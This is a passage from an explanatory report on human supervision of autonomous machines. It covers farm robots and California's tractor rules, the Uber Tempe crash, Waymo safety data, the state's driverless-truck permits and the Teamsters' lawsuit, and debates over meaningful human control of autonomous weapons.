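| Option 2: supervised testing | Testing with an observer nearby | Testing with an observer nearby | Testing with a safety driver or an observer |
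| Option 3: approval of each machine | Possible after approval | Possible after approval | Possible after approval, probably with the most difficulty |
| Option 4: no new rule | As now | As now | As now |

None of the three machines fits the memo's class. At 2.2 miles an hour, the sprayer would also exceed the speed limit. Even Monarch's tractor, the only one Cal/OSHA had put through a trial, had twice the permitted horsepower. A first rule for this class would have produced evidence about machines that few growers use for this work.

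Weight is also an odd test for a sprayer. Alioto told the board that growers already have to clear people away before spraying, so the driver is often the only person exposed to the chemical. The GUSS sprayer would be dangerous in a crowded field, but growers have no reason to use it in one. A 400-pound robot that follows a harvest crew all day could injure more people, even if the injuries were less severe. Kennedy's proposal to begin with particular tasks in empty fields matches the danger better than the memo's class does, and Berg agreed at the meeting that pesticide spraying was a good candidate.

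Starting with empty fields can show how often a machine leaves its boundary, loses its position or needs rescuing, but it produces no evidence about working near people. For many kinds of farm work, "you need to have people around", as Little told Rice Farming. If California wants driverless machines to do that work, it will eventually need a version of the second or third option, with reports of near misses.

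### Eight drivers or one supervisor

The economic case for removing the operator depends on how many machines one person may supervise. Eight sprayers pulled by tractors need eight drivers, or 80 hours of work in a ten-hour shift. One person can supervise up to eight driverless GUSS sprayers, which takes 10 hours of work. Both arrangements also need people to refill the tanks. If a rule required one observer for each machine, the total would return to 80 hours, and the farm would have paid for the automation as well. With one observer for every two machines, the total would be 40 hours. European rules set no such ratio.

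How many jobs disappear depends on how many drivers the farm could have hired. If it could hire drivers for all eight sprayers, replacing them with one supervisor removes seven jobs. If it could find only five drivers, the change removes four jobs, but the farm also runs three sprayers that would have stood idle, which is 60 per cent more sprayers than before. Monarch's chief executive, Praveen Penmetsa, told the board that growers intended to keep their drivers and have them watch the tractors. Growers can keep their drivers while they have other work for them, but they cannot have every driver watch tractors if the machines are also to save most of the labour.

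Growers describe a shortage of workers. Larry Jacobs, who grows organic vegetables on the Central Coast, told the board that fewer people want to do the work and that autonomous tractors had made his staff's jobs easier. But Harrison pointed out in 2022 that no worker had come forward to support Monarch's petition. The unions and farm worker groups that spoke opposed it. Growers would save the wages that drivers lost, so the growers' enthusiasm is weak evidence of what drivers want.

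The safety benefits are easier to defend for some tasks than for others. Little calls autonomous vehicles "the ultimate engineering control" because they keep people off the machine, where they could be hurt. This argument is very strong for spraying, because the field is already empty and the machine has almost nobody to hit.

Operating tractors without a driver plausibly reduces harm from rollovers, but the trial could not measure this benefit. Monarch described rollovers as the leading cause of deaths and injuries on tractors, and its own tractor had a sensor that shut it down before it tipped. But the variance forbade autonomous work in the sloped areas of one of the two vineyards, where rollovers would be most likely. Part of the protection also requires no change in the law, because a manufacturer can fit the same sensor to a tractor with a driver, and Monarch's tractor would not run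 with a driver aboard unless the seatbelt was fastened.

When a tractor works beside a harvest crew, the safety argument favors keeping a driver, because everyone on foot is exposed to a collision and automation removes only the driver from danger. Katten worried that the sensors would fail to detect someone who had fallen in the tractor's path. Stock saw value in having both sensors and a driver, because each can catch some of what the other misses. A driver with little to do may stop paying attention, as Fitts and colleagues warned in 1951, so the combination needs testing too. The current rule allows that test on any farm in California, with crews present and someone in the seat who can stop the tractor.

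## Driverless taxis and trucks

California requires a person at the controls of a tractor that works among farm workers, but it allows driverless taxis in crowded cities. In April 2026 the state also made it possible for heavy trucks to drive themselves on its highways after stages of testing, which the tractor rule lacks. Unions and some legislators still want a person in the cab. Whether that would make the vehicles safer depends on what the person can do when the software fails.

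### Who responds when the system fails

SAE International, an engineering society, divides driving automation into six levels in its standard J3016. California's Department of Motor Vehicles uses the 2021 edition in its testing rules, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*. The standard treats driving as everything a driver does from moment to moment, such as steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination.

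The standard also defines a "fallback", the response when the system fails or the vehicle leaves the conditions it was designed for. A person can take over the driving, or either the person or the system can bring the vehicle to a stable stop.

| Level | Who drives | Who performs the fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No automation | The person, perhaps with warnings or momentary emergency braking | The person |
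| 1. Driver assistance | The system steers or controls the speed, and the person does the rest | The person, at once |
| 2. Partial automation | The system steers and controls the speed, while the person watches the road | The person, at once |
| 3. Conditional automation | The system, within set conditions | The person, when the system asks |
| 4. High automation | The system, within set conditions | The system |
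| 5. Full automation | The system, wherever a person could drive | The system |

As with surgical robots, a higher level does not mean that a vehicle is more capable or safer. A car that steers itself along a motorway at 70 mph while its driver watches is at Level 2, but a shuttle that circles a car park at 10 mph with nobody watching is at Level 4.

Level 3 is the most awkward level for the driver, who may stop watching the road but must be ready to resume driving. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, this "fallback-ready user" must sit in the driver's seat and respond to requests from the car, and also to evident failures when there is no request.

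Driverless taxis are at Level 4. While companies develop such a vehicle, they usually put a test driver in it to perform the fallback that the software will eventually perform alone. California still classes the vehicle as autonomous, because the level depends on what the designers intend. A vehicle classed as autonomous can therefore depend on a person for safety during testing.

### The crash in Tempe

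At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and a test driver sat alone at the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

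| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar detected her, and the software classified her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | It classified her as a stationary vehicle |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | It switched several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle |
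| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's path, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path, with no room left to steer around her, and held back the brakes |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The test driver took the steering wheel |

The Uber car was going about 44 miles an hour and was some 110 metres from Herzberg when its radar detected her. Hard braking would have stopped it in about 30 metres, but it hit her at 39 miles an hour. Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

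Uber had also limited the braking in three ways. It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Uber's software waited one second after detecting an emergency before it braked, to avoid stopping hard for false alarms. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software only alerted the driver and slowed the car gradually, instead of braking hard to reduce the impact.

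Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 miles an hour in the other three.

The one-second wait also made the car hit her faster. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from 1.2 seconds before the impact, it would have hit her at roughly 17 miles an hour instead of 39. The actual speed would have been slightly higher, since brakes take a moment to reach full force. The wait was partly meant to let the test driver take over, but the alert sounded only when the wait ended, a fifth of a second before the impact.

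The driver was not ready to brake. According to the NTSB, the driver's phone was streaming a television programme, and the driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down towards it. The last glance down began about six seconds before the crash and ended about one second before it, so it covered nearly all the time in which an attentive person could have braked.

The way Uber supervised its drivers had made this more likely. In autumn 2017 it reduced the crew from two people to one. A camera faced the driver, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also criticised Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and noted that Herzberg was impaired and had crossed outside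 a crosswalk.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

### Why a second driver may not add control

Psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the driver's situation 35 years earlier in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about control rooms and process plants. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to check that the machine does it properly. They also leave that person the parts they couldn't automate, which tend to be the hardest.

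Fitts and colleagues had already warned that people monitor poorly, lose skills they seldom use and cannot take over well if they haven't been following events. Bainbridge cited research on radar watchkeeping which found that even motivated people cannot maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails. And an operator whose skills have faded takes over only when something is wrong and the job needs more skill than usual.

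Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs help, may require the greatest investment in training people. The Tempe crash fits most of her account, but she described operators whose attention fades despite their efforts, whereas this driver had a programme playing. A firm that checked its cameras could have prevented that, but experiments on automation bias suggest that a driver watching the road would still have been a concern.

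Test drivers are still useful, because early software makes mistakes often enough to keep them alert. Suppose a driver covers 60,000 miles in a working year, which is 2,000 hours at 30 miles an hour. If the driver has to intervene every 100 miles, that is 600 times a year, which is enough to stay in practice. If intervention is needed only every 100,000 miles, most drivers go a whole year without an emergency, and then have a second or two to respond to their first. As the software improves, a supervisor adds less safety, because there are fewer errors to catch and the supervisor catches a smaller share of them.

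After the crash, Uber again put two people in each car and monitored them in real time. It also made the car less dependent on them by keeping Volvo's braking switched on and removing the one-second wait. The NTSB reported that, in the same situation, the revised software would have begun braking about four seconds before the impact.

California's current rules concentrate on the test driver's qualifications and fitness to drive. Drivers need a clean record, training in the system's limits and practice in recovering from dangerous situations. Truck test drivers must also obey limits on working hours and take drug tests. The sections on test drivers require them to watch the road and be able to take over immediately, but do not require a camera or any other check that they do so.

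### Crash rates with nobody at the wheel

The best data on driverless cars come from Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (*Traffic Injury Prevention*, 2024), Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano found that the company's cars had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, against an estimated 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. These figures include crashes that other road users caused.

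A larger 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues in the same journal covered 56.7 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and compared different kinds of crash.

| Kind of crash | Waymo's rate compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions between vehicles at intersections, with an injury | 96% lower | 87% to 99% lower |
| Any crash with a suspected serious injury or death | 85% lower | 39% to 99% lower |

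Injury crashes with pedestrians were also 92 per cent less frequent, and those with cyclists and with motorcyclists were each 82 per cent less frequent. The interval for serious injuries is wide because there were few of them. Waymo's own tally reached 127 million miles in September 2025, with 91 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than its human benchmark.

Waymo employees wrote both papers, but outsiders can check the number of crashes because US companies have to report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal road safety agency. Outsiders still depend on Waymo for the number of miles. The human benchmark involves more judgement because people do not report every crash to the police. The researchers raise the human rate to account for unreported injury crashes, which federal estimates put at about a third of all injury crashes. Without this correction, the human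 rate in the first study would be about 1.9 per million miles, still three times Waymo's.

A 2024 study by researchers at Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re offers a partial check based on insurance claims rather than police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, they counted two bodily injury claims, where they would have expected 26 from human drivers, and nine property damage claims, where they would have expected 78. Insurers have good reason to get such numbers right, but the study was not independent of Waymo.

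Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida, who had no such tie, compared crashes of automated and ordinary vehicles in similar circumstances in *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (2024). Automated vehicles were less likely to crash in most situations, but their odds of crashing were about five times those of ordinary vehicles at dawn or dusk and twice as high in turns. The data mixed several companies' vehicles, and a study that starts from crashes cannot give a rate per mile. The results are a reason to look for weaknesses in particular conditions, but they don't contradict Waymo's average.

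These results cover too few miles to compare death rates with confidence. At the US average of about 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 1.6 deaths in 127 million miles, so even a record of no deaths would prove little. Almost all the miles in the published comparisons were also on city streets, whereas long-distance trucks spend most of their time on highways. Waymo's record shows that very low crash rates are possible, but not that a new company's truck is safe.

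### Blocked fire engines and remote staff

Crash statistics also leave out cases where a driverless car blocks a fire engine without hitting anything. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded more than 50 cases in which driverless cars got in its way. In September 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) reported that robotaxis had again made headlines that year for impeding emergency crews. Delaying an ambulance by a minute could lead to a death, but no one has published an estimate of how much harm these delays do.

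The usual safeguard is a person in an office, and California distinguishes two kinds of remote worker. A remote driver steers or brakes the vehicle in real time. A remote assistant only gives the vehicle information, advice or a new goal, or tells it to stop, while the software does the driving. For example, if a car stops at a row of traffic cones, an assistant might confirm that the left side is open, and the car then plans its own path.

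Like the supervisors of sprayers and warehouse vehicles, remote staff can deal with problems that can wait but are too slow to prevent most collisions. California's rules give companies 30 seconds to answer a call from emergency services, whereas the software in Tempe had 5.6 seconds to avoid the collision. Remote assistance can also fail when many cars have the same problem at once, even if there are enough staff for a normal day. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at intersections across the city. Waymo said the cars could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation first, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

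California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that emergency officials could now close an area to driverless vehicles electronically. Vehicles inside must leave, and none may enter. A company must send the order to its fleet within two minutes, but that deadline doesn't cover clearing the area. Staff must also be able to stop a vehicle remotely, though firefighters' complaints are often about stopped cars. Firefighters would rather move the cars themselves, which the rules guarantee only if the vehicle has a manual override.

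The California DMV weakened two of its proposals after companies objected. The first would have required all remote drivers and assistants to let emergency officials move the vehicle, but makers of vehicles without ordinary controls doubted that they could comply. The second would have required each remote assistant to hold a permit. The DMV explained in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that assistants do not drive and that permits would be a burden because assistants change jobs often. Assistants now need training and an ordinary driving licence, while remote drivers need a permit and a clean record. The distinction is reasonable for steering, but an assistant who wrongly confirms that a lane is open can still send a car into a fire scene.

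### California's stages for heavy trucks

Until April 2026, California banned autonomous vehicles with a weight rating of 10,001 pounds or more from its public roads. It was the only state with such a ban, according to DiFeliciantonio's *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (2026). Companies developed their trucks elsewhere, especially in Texas, the law firm Sidley Austin writes in *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Under the new permit system, manufacturers go through four stages.

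1. Before using public roads, the company tests the truck in controlled conditions that resemble its intended routes. It shows that it can pay $5 million in damages, and describes its "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the truck poses no unreasonable risk.
2. With a first permit, which costs $3,600 for up to ten vehicles, the truck drives itself with a test driver in the seat. It must cover 500,000 miles in this way, at least 100,000 of them in California. The rest may come from other states if the roads, speeds and weather are comparable.
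3. With a second permit, the truck drives with nobody in the seat. The company must certify that it performs its own fallback, list the conditions it cannot handle, monitor its communication link and give emergency crews a plan for dealing with it. This stage also requires 500,000 miles, again with up to 400,000 from elsewhere.
4. With a deployment permit, the company may offer a commercial service. Certain later changes to how the trucks operate require another 250,000 miles.

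The corresponding figure for cars and other light vehicles is 50,000 miles in each testing stage. All driverless trucks must keep to routes legal for their size. They may use streets with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and fuel stations. The state excludes oversize loads, household removals, bulk liquids in tankers and hazardous materials that require a warning placard.

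A test of half a million miles is far too short to show that a driverless truck is safer than a human driver. According to federal figures, large trucks had some 117,000 injury crashes in 327 billion miles in 2021, or about 0.36 per million miles. A driverless truck that completed 500,000 miles without an injury crash could still, at 95 per cent confidence, have a rate as high as 6 per million, nearly 17 times the human rate. Showing with the same confidence that its rate is no higher than the human one would take more than 8 million miles without an injury crash.

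The mileage can therefore be used to identify only trucks that drive much worse than people. Most of the evidence that a truck is safe has to come from the safety case, which the DMV may ask outside experts to review. Because companies write their own safety cases and choose which standards to follow, the quality of that review matters more than the number of miles.

The DMV has also changed what companies must report. They used to count "disengagements", each time a test driver or the system switched off the automated driving. The DMV dropped this requirement because drivers often switch the system off as a precaution or for routine reasons, so the counts were a poor measure of safety. Companies now report miles travelled, collisions, hard braking, vehicles stranded in a traffic lane, and system failures that make a test driver take over.

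The old count rewarded companies for discouraging their drivers from stepping in. But the new definition of a failure requires a "malfunction", and it's not obvious that the Tempe software malfunctioned, since much of what it did followed from its design. If a test driver had braked in time, that would have counted as a disengagement under the old system. Under the new one, Uber might have argued that it had nothing to report, unless the braking was hard enough to count by itself.

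The DMV can respond to what it learns by limiting a company's fleet size, speed, area or operation in bad weather, without cancelling its permit. Police can send the company a notice when one of its vehicles breaks a traffic law.

### The first permits and the Teamsters' lawsuit

*US Drivers' Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation* (Herger, 2026) reports that Kodiak, a developer of autonomous trucks, received the first truck permit in August 2026. *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* (Lockridge, 2026) reported on 18 August that its competitor Aurora was also among the first. These must be permits for testing with a driver, because companies need 100,000 miles of such testing in California before they can apply for the next stage.

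On 5 August, Teamsters California, a union body that represents truck drivers among others, sued the DMV in Alameda County. Much of the case is about procedure. A state agency must study the economic effects of a new regulation in detail if the costs or benefits will exceed $50 million in the first year. The DMV estimated the cost at $5.8 million and skipped the study. Riquelmy's *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* reports that the union's complaint estimates almost $288 million in direct costs, and almost $576 million including indirect costs.

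The union's estimate is about 50 times the DMV's, largely because the union counts what companies would spend on trucks, buildings, technicians and test drivers when they enter the state. The suit could therefore succeed even if the trucks eliminated no jobs in their first year. The union asks the court to set the new rules aside, which would restore the old prohibition, but the DMV could adopt the same rules again after a proper study.

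News reports give different numbers for the jobs at risk. In its complaint, quoted by Riquelmy, the union claims that driverless trucks have "the potential to eventually wipe out" the jobs of more than 200,000 employed semi-truck drivers in California. TopMark Funding's *Teamsters Sues California DMV Over Autonomous Trucking Rules* also quotes the next sentence, in which the union adds that a "similarly large number" of self-employed drivers of smaller commercial vehicles "could also be impacted". Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, writes that around 400,000 people could lose their jobs, which combines the two groups and counts everyone who could be affected as someone who could lose their job.

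DiFeliciantonio refers to hundreds of thousands of union jobs, but the 200,000 figure in the complaint covers employees whether or not they belong to a union. Teamsters California represents about 250,000 people in several industries, so its members are very unlikely to hold most of those jobs.

The figure of 200,000 is an upper limit, since it is based on trucks eventually replacing every employed driver, including those who unload goods or make deliveries in places the trucks cannot go. The union accuses the DMV of asserting that no jobs would be lost. That may be true in the first year, when every test truck has a driver, but it is hard to believe for the policy as a whole, because one reason for building the trucks is to spend less on drivers.

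### Laws that would put a person on board

California's legislature passed bills in 2023 (AB 316) and 2024 (AB 2286) that would have required a trained person in every heavy autonomous vehicle. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, saying that state regulators already had the authority they needed. Xavier Becerra, a 2026 candidate for governor, promised to reverse the DMV's truck rules, according to Teamsters California (2026). A new governor could therefore change the policy without a new law.

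In 2025, members of Boston's city council also proposed an ordinance that would require a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles, and the Teamsters backed a similar bill for all of Massachusetts. Texas, by contrast, passed a law that year letting companies carry goods and passengers without a human driver once the state has authorised them, according to Texas DMV's *Chapter 220* (2025).

The union's safety argument is that a mistake by a truck can do much more damage than one by a robotaxi. Peter Finn, who co-chairs Teamsters California, stresses that trucks can be 16 times as heavy as robotaxis and travel at highway speed. At 65 miles an hour, such a truck has more than 100 times the kinetic energy of a robotaxi at 25. This is a good reason to demand better evidence for trucks than for taxis, but a weaker reason to demand a passive supervisor, who would have the same difficulty as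 Uber's test driver, in a vehicle that takes longer to stop.

A person on board could still help with slower problems, such as a burst tyre, a shifting load or a police officer directing traffic by hand. Handling these would suit a person better than watching an empty road, but it might not require a person in every truck.

A person in the cab may have no control over the truck. In May 2025, soon after Aurora began driverless deliveries in Texas, it put an observer in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer, but said the observer would not drive. A law that required only that a human be "present" would allow this arrangement. Teamsters California cites a poll in which four out of five Californian voters supported such a law, and according to the union, the poll used the word "present".

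A mandate would affect jobs more directly, by keeping one worker in each truck. But like a rule requiring one observer for each sprayer, it would also remove much of the reason to buy the machine. Federal law limits truckers to 11 hours of driving before a 10-hour break. In California's test stage, that limit applies even while the software drives. At an average of 60 miles an hour, a 1,000-mile trip takes about 17 hours without a driver and about 27 with one, because the driver has to rest on the way. Riquelmy reports that Aurora has already driven that distance without a driver.

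Employers claim that they cannot find enough drivers. William Hall, who owns a trucking company at the Port of Oakland, told ABC7 that finding and keeping them is usually a company's biggest problem (*California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback*, 2026). If so, some driverless trucks would fill vacancies. But higher pay would also attract drivers, and the shortage may exist only at the wages companies offer. Neither claim shows that a safety rule is the right way to protect drivers' incomes. Retraining or payments to displaced drivers would protect those incomes without deciding how the trucks operate.

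Supporters of local control also object that the state licenses robotaxis in California, while city councils such as San Diego's can call for safeguards. A 2024 bill, SB 915, would have given cities a say, but its sponsor withdrew it. The Teamsters want to move the decision from the DMV to the legislature, according to their statement in Used Car News' *Union Group Slams Truck Regulations*. City officials know best where fire engines get stuck, but a truck that crosses thirty cities cannot easily obey thirty rules about who must be on board. The case for local control is therefore much stronger for closing a street in an emergency than for requiring a human operator.

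### What a delay would cost

A rule that keeps driverless vehicles off the road also keeps people driving, and some of them will crash. Let *h* be the number of injury crashes per million miles for human drivers, *m* the number for driverless vehicles, and *r* the share of driverless miles that would replace human driving instead of adding to traffic. Delaying 10 million driverless miles causes 10(*rh* − *m*) additional injury crashes. If the result is negative, the delay prevents crashes.

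The first row below uses the rates from Waymo's study of 7.1 million miles. A rate of 0.6 over that distance is only about four crashes. Chance could produce so few even if the true rate were 1.4, the rate used in the third and fourth rows.

| Assumptions | *h* | *m* | *r* | Effect of the delay per 10 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published rates, every mile replaces a human one | 2.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 22 more injury crashes |
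| No correction for unreported human crashes | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 13 more |
| The same, and Waymo was lucky | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1 | 5 more |
| The same, and 40% of the miles are extra traffic | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.6 | About 3 fewer |
| Published human rate, but a new company's cars crash 25% more often than people | 2.8 | 3.5 | 1 | 7 fewer |

Three unfavourable assumptions must all hold to reverse the result for Waymo's taxis, and one of them, that Waymo's record is due to luck, is unlikely given the larger study. For a company with no record, any one of these assumptions is enough. This favours restrictions based on each company's results over a single rule for all driverless cars.

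Unlike a complete delay, an operator mandate lets companies keep running the cars with a person inside. If that person prevented 30 per cent of the car's injury crashes, a generous assumption given how poorly people keep watch, then at the published rates there would be about two fewer injury crashes for every 10 million miles driven with an operator, and 22 more for every 10 million miles that returned to human drivers. The mandate would then reduce injuries only if companies kept running at least 92 per cent of the miles. They probably would not, because they would have to pay a driver's wages on every trip.

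Nobody can yet do this calculation for trucks with a measured value of *m*. Human truck drivers have about 3.6 injury crashes per 10 million miles. If driverless trucks halved that rate, delaying 10 million miles of driverless trucking would cause about two additional injury crashes. If they raised it by half, the delay would prevent about two. Reason Foundation's *Organized labor takes aim at California's driverless truck rules* predicts that driverless vehicles, including trucks, will dramatically improve road safety. The safety record of driverless taxis makes that plausible, but only crash data from driverless trucks can establish it for trucks.

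Comparing crash counts also leaves out how driverless cars improve with experience. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation modelled the effect of allowing driverless cars once they are 10 per cent safer than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. The earlier start saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, sometimes hundreds of thousands over several decades. Their model assumed that the cars would keep improving and that the public would tolerate the crashes meanwhile. The second assumption may not hold, since Uber stopped all its road tests for months after one death.

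### Whether the law should ban human drivers

If driverless cars become clearly safer than human drivers, the argument for requiring a human operator could become an argument against human driving. In *When human beings are like drunk robots* (2017), Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, philosophers at Monash University in Australia, argued that it is wrong to allow driverless cars on the road while they are more dangerous than people, and wrong to let people drive once the cars are safer. They reasoned that a human driver would then be like a robot with badly impaired software, which nobody would license.

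The argument for banning human driving relies on a principle that most people already accept. The law forbids drunk driving because it puts others at much greater risk than the driver's freedom or convenience can justify. If ordinary sober drivers caused five times as many injuries as driverless vehicles, it would be hard to explain why the same reasoning did not apply to them. Pedestrians would have the strongest claim to a ban, because they bear the risk without choosing it.

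Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids replied in *Automated Cars Meet Human Drivers* (2018) that people who want to drive could accept extra precautions instead of a ban, such as a device that stops a drunk person from starting the car and another that keeps it within the speed limit. Since drinking and speeding contribute to a large share of deaths, these devices might remove much of the difference in risk while still letting people drive. The law normally prefers the less restrictive measure if it protects others about as well.

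This reply depends on how much of the safety gap between human drivers and driverless cars the precautions remove. The kind of emergency braking that Uber switched off would probably have saved Elaine Herzberg, and it works just as well with a person at the wheel. But no device makes an inattentive driver look left at a junction, and Waymo's advantage is greatest in avoiding collisions at intersections. Even if driverless cars are safer, some people might not be able to afford them, and others need to travel on farm tracks or in snowstorms, where Level 4 cars do not operate. Sparrow and Howard's conclusion would not apply until a driverless car could take those people where they need to go.

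## Autonomous weapons and armed police robots

Autonomous weapons are built to destroy things or kill people, so a low accident rate cannot settle whether the law should allow them, as it might for driverless taxis. Governments have discussed a treaty on these weapons since 2014, but in November 2026 they failed to agree even to negotiate one. American cities and states are arguing about armed police robots, which usually have very little autonomy because an officer steers them.

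According to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026), the most commonly cited definition of an autonomous weapon comes from a US Defense Department directive. It covers a system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone that searches a valley for tanks and attacks any it finds is autonomous in this sense, but a missile that an officer aims at one particular tank is not, even if it steers itself there.

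### Human control in a single attack

Article 36, a British group that campaigns on weapons law, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, in a paper on British policy. The group called for such control over each attack and left governments to define "meaningful". In later papers, it asked for predictable technology, accurate information for the user, a chance to intervene in time, and accountability. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions that were more abstract. The system must respond to the reasons that matter to the people responsible for it, and its outcomes must be traceable to at least one person who understood what it could do.

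An officer who wants to destroy a mobile air-defence radar can launch a drone that circles over an area, recognises the radar by its signal and dives into it, roughly as Israel's Harpy has done since the 1990s. To control this attack, the officer first needs to know which signals trigger the drone, how often it mistakes a civilian radar for a military one, and what stands near the likely target. Information about the surroundings must be current, because a photograph from last week would not show an ambulance station that has since opened next door.

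The officer also has to limit the area the drone searches and how long it searches. Suppose objects that the drone could mistake for its target turn up at a rate of 0.02 per square kilometre per hour, and it attacks one in twenty of them. If it searches 100 square kilometres for six hours, it will on average meet 12 such objects and wrongly attack 0.6 of them. If it searches 4 square kilometres for half an hour with the same recognition software, the average falls to 0.002 wrongful attacks, which is 300 times lower.

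The ability to intervene is harder to guarantee. Armies want autonomy partly because an enemy can jam the radio link to a remotely piloted drone, and the same jamming stops anyone from recalling an autonomous one. A drone that aborts when it loses the link gives the officer more control than one that carries on. Even with a working link, an officer watching many drones may be as inattentive as the test driver in Tempe.

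Finally, someone must be accountable for the result. In this case, that is mainly the officer who chose the area and time, but the people who tested the drone share responsibility if they understated its error rate. An investigator would need records of both the officer's decision and the testing.

### Judgement and command as alternatives

The US directive, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It avoids the word "control". A commander can exercise judgement before launch and have no further influence on the weapon. In 2018 the United States told the treaty talks that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

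The directive permits autonomous weapons, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. Some are exempt, such as supervised guns that defend a ship against sudden missile attacks. The department can change this rule by itself, and it is doing so. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, but the government had published no new version by late September, according to Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a Xinhua report on a *Washington Post* article.

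Anthropic, an AI supplier, has also tried to set limits by seeking assurances that the Pentagon would not use its models for autonomous weapons. The government refused any restrictions. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

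Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They argue that "control" implies machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. Their model is mission command, a Prussian tradition in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation, its constraints and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to carry it out.

That fairly describes where armies are heading, but it misrepresents Article 36's idea, which never required anyone to steer the drone. The proposal is also modeled on a relationship between people. A lieutenant can work out what a vague order must have meant, refuse an unlawful one, and stand trial. Hepworth and colleagues themselves rate machines "Yes and No" on several principles of mission command, depending on context.

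| Phrase | What it requires of a person | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Understand, limit and answer for each attack, and be able to intervene | How much control is "meaningful" |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Exercise judgement over the use of force, perhaps long before the attack | What is appropriate, which the department decides |
| Meaningful human command | Set the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk | Whether the machine can interpret them as a soldier would |

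All three would permit the half-hour search for one radar. They differ on an order to destroy every air-defence radar in a region over the next month. Command could cover that order if the constraints were clear, and a general might judge it appropriate, but nobody would have considered the individual attacks.

### The text on the table in Geneva

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and incendiaries. Since 2023 its expert group has had a mandate to formulate the elements of an "instrument", which leaves open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair collected proposals in a draft, and at a session in September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from it. A year later the number had passed 70, according to *Over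 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision Research, which tracks governments' positions for the campaign Stop Killer Robots.

The December 2025 version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention in those tasks. The definition still applies if a person has set the type of target beforehand, so it covers the drone that hunts radars.

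The outright prohibitions are narrow, and most of what they cover is already illegal with any weapon. They apply to weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering, to attacks on civilians, and to weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) requires.

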